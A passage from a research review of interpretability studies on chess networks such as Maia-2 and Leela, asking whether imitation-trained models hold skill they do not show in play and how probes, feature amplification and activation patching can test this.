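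The rating enters Maia-2 in its two transformer blocks. For each concept, Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe after each block at each of the 11 rating settings, using up to 5,000 positions with the concept and as many without it. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest.

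Maia-2's design makes this stability less surprising. The network extracts features from the board without using the rating, which affects only how the two blocks later combine those features. The residual stream carries the original features forward, so simple facts about the board were likely to remain readable at every setting.

Earlier probes in *Maia-2* suggest that other information does vary with the rating setting. Past the point where the rating enters the network, probe accuracy for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position rose with the setting. Accuracy stayed flat for two simpler facts, whether the player has both bishops and whether the player can capture the queen. The 172 concepts in the newer study are mostly simple facts like these. At a low setting, Maia-2 may therefore keep such facts but lose some of the information about how much they matter.

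Jiao and colleagues then tried to recover the better moves in two ways. In the first, they froze everything except the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters, and retrained that layer to pick the best move at every rating setting. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions.

In the second, they kept all of Maia-2's weights and amplified features related to the concept. To find these features they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. Amplifying randomly chosen features served as a control. On positions held back from training, the share of best moves was:

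| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

At settings too low for Maia-2 to find the best move unaided, the retrained layers cut the blunder rate from 52.5% to 8.0%, while amplifying features instead cut it to 32.1%. Amplification changed the probes' accuracy at detecting the concepts by less than a percentage point on average.

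To check whether a retrained layer had learned special rules for the low-rating activations, Jiao and colleagues trained output layers only on activations from the highest setting. These layers still found 80.0% of the best moves in the lowest band.

The choice of positions is a more serious problem. Each output layer was retrained only on positions where the best move deals with one particular concept. If that concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5, the best move will often be to capture on e5, and a layer could score well by favouring all such captures. The retrained layers did worse than the original one on positions chosen for other concepts, in every band except the lowest. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that each layer draws on knowledge of its own concept, but a shortcut would produce the same pattern. Training the same layers on a network with random weights would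 show how well they can score using shortcuts alone. Amplifying features has a related weakness, because the experimenter chooses which concept to amplify, while a player has to notice unaided which one matters in the position.

Jiao and colleagues selected positions where Maia-2 plays the best move at a higher rating setting, so the network can find these moves. Their results make it likely that much of what it needs to do so is still present at the low setting. The results don't locate the mechanism, because the rating enters the network well before the output layer. A comparison with reinforcement learning should also test a clone like this at its strongest setting, because an RL policy that beats Maia-2 set to 1100 may only have learned to play like Maia-2 set to 2000.

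### Winning moves that Leela's last layers override

The 172 concepts describe the current board, so they can't show whether a network represents moves it might play later. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of such moves in a 15-layer Leela network that keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't.

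For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the strong network's choice of move but had little effect on the weak one's. They ran the strong network on the changed position and copied its activations for one square, at one layer, into its run on the original position. If the correct move then became less likely, the original activations for that square had held information the network needed.

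The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average drop was only 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination. A probe also identified the second move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

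Jenner and colleagues found that one route the information takes is through attention weights, which control how much information passes from one square to another. When they set just one of about 1.5 million attention weights to zero, the one linking the second move's destination to the first move's, the log-odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though this varies greatly between positions.

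In those puzzles, the network plays the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles where it plays a different move. They used the logit lens, which feeds each layer's activations straight into the part of the network that chooses moves, to see what the network would play if it stopped at that layer. In many of the puzzles that the full network fails, a middle layer ranks the correct move first and a later layer ranks it lower.

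Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's expected score was higher for the correct move than for the one it chose.

Like pass@k, looking for the right answer in every layer can succeed by luck. If 15 layers each had an independent 5% chance of picking the correct move, at least one would do so 54% of the time. Luck can't explain most of these cases, though, because in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles the correct move was still ranked first just before the last step of the final layer. Probes could also read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

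The later layers increasingly favour safe moves, so Sandmann and colleagues tried to reverse that preference. They computed a direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at the second-to-last layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

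But the push also found correct moves that no layer had ranked first, besides restoring moves that the last layers had demoted. With it, the network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that, of the 519 newly solved puzzles, roughly 280 had been forgotten and 240 had not been solved at any layer. The push probably also makes the network favour attacking moves, which helps in puzzles but may not help in ordinary games.

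Removing the last layer would not help either. That layer demotes some winning sacrifices, but it adds about 600 Elo overall. In games where the move ranked highest was always played, the policy read from the second-to-last layer was rated 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

Both studies examined a network that imitates search, so they demonstrate the method but don't settle whether clones of human players have competence they don't show in play. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that generates Leela's training data, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Since the network was trained to imitate that search, the low probability it gave the correct move was a mistake. A human clone that gave the move the same low probability could be correctly predicting that people rarely play it.

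Whether a human clone computes such a move probably depends on whose games it learned from. Karvonen's models and Maia-2 learned from players of widely varying strength, and a network can't predict the strong players well without finding good moves. Computing a sacrifice that beginners never play would do little to improve the predictions of a clone trained only on beginners' games.

### Concepts that human games rarely use

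Researchers can also start from the stronger agent and look for knowledge that human games don't supply. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely through self-play. They searched its activations for directions that represent chess concepts and gave each concept a novelty score. The score compares how well the concept can be reconstructed from AlphaZero's activation patterns on its own games and on human games. A concept counts as novel if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstruct it better.

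The researchers also required that another network could learn each concept from examples, which removed directions that were unusual but useless. Four grandmasters then studied positions illustrating some of the concepts and became better at solving other positions of the same kind. Only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice.

Schut and colleagues ran both sets of games through AlphaZero, so the novelty score measures which concepts human positions bring out in AlphaZero's activations. A network cloned from human play would have different activations for the same positions, so the score doesn't show what such a clone would lack. AlphaZero was also never trained to imitate humans, so the score can't separate what reinforcement learning adds to imitation from what it teaches on its own.

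The method could still be useful for an agent that began as a clone. Researchers could find a concept in the RL policy, collect positions that do and don't show it, and train a probe to detect it in the clone. If the probe succeeded, reinforcement learning would not have had to create the concept. The researchers would then need to amplify the concept in the clone to see whether it affects the choice of move, since a network can represent a concept without using it.

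### When a failed probe means absence

A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the network may hold the information in a form that the probe's labels don't match. Karvonen recounts an example from the board game Othello, where Li and colleagues could read the board from a language model's activations only with a nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues later succeeded with a linear probe by labelling discs according to whether they belonged to the player about to move, which is how the model represented them, instead of by colour. If a black disc registers as +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, a linear probe trained to find black discs on all turns has no consistent signal to learn from.

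Probe results also depend on which layer is tested. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a strong chess network with 270 million parameters for human concepts such as control of the centre. Their probes reached up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. A researcher who tested only the deeper layers might have concluded that the network barely represents these concepts.

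A failed intervention is just as easy to misread. Jucys and colleagues switched off attention outputs in the Minecraft RL agent one at a time, 8,192 for each frame of a short episode. Switching off a single output noticeably changed the agent's probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain. When the probability was near 0% or 100%, no single output made much difference, although the agent was presumably still using some of them.

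A concept can therefore be called absent only relative to a kind of probe, a set of layers and an amount of training data, much as a skill can be called new only relative to a number of attempts. The best control would be to train the same probe on the RL policy. Suppose the probe reads a concept with 90% accuracy there, but at every layer does no better on the clone than on a network with random weights. The labels and the probe evidently work, so the clone either lacks the concept or stores it in a form this probe can't read. A nonlinear probe could help decide between these, provided it too fails on the random network.

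### Following the same features through reinforcement learning

Nobody appears to have published the direct experiment, which would probe a clone and then track the same features through reinforcement learning. Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that training on game results undoes the kind of override that Sandmann and colleagues found. The near misses their networks recovered fit this conjecture, but the researchers measured output probabilities rather than internal features, and they used a larger Leela network than the override study did.

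In the closest work in Minecraft, Jucys and colleagues studied only one saved version of the agent, taken after reinforcement learning. They found that it mistakes a villager in brown clothes, standing still under leaves, for a tree trunk, and punches the villager to death in about 30% of episodes. Running the clone in the same scene would show whether the mistake came from imitation or from the later training.

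Shen and colleagues have released saved chess networks that provide much of the material for this test. Researchers could train a probe on the starting network, for example to predict the destination of the player's second move, and apply it unchanged to later versions. Suppose the probe is equally accurate on every version, but erasing the signal it reads lowers the correct move's probability much more after training than before. Reinforcement learning would then have made the network rely more on something it already represented. If probes trained on the starting network failed, but probes trained on later versions succeeded, the case for a new representation would be stronger.

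Another test would attach the trained network's output layer to the starting network. If the hybrid solved most of the newly solved puzzles, the starting network's earlier layers must already have held enough information to choose those moves. Failure would be ambiguous, because training may have changed how those layers encode the information.
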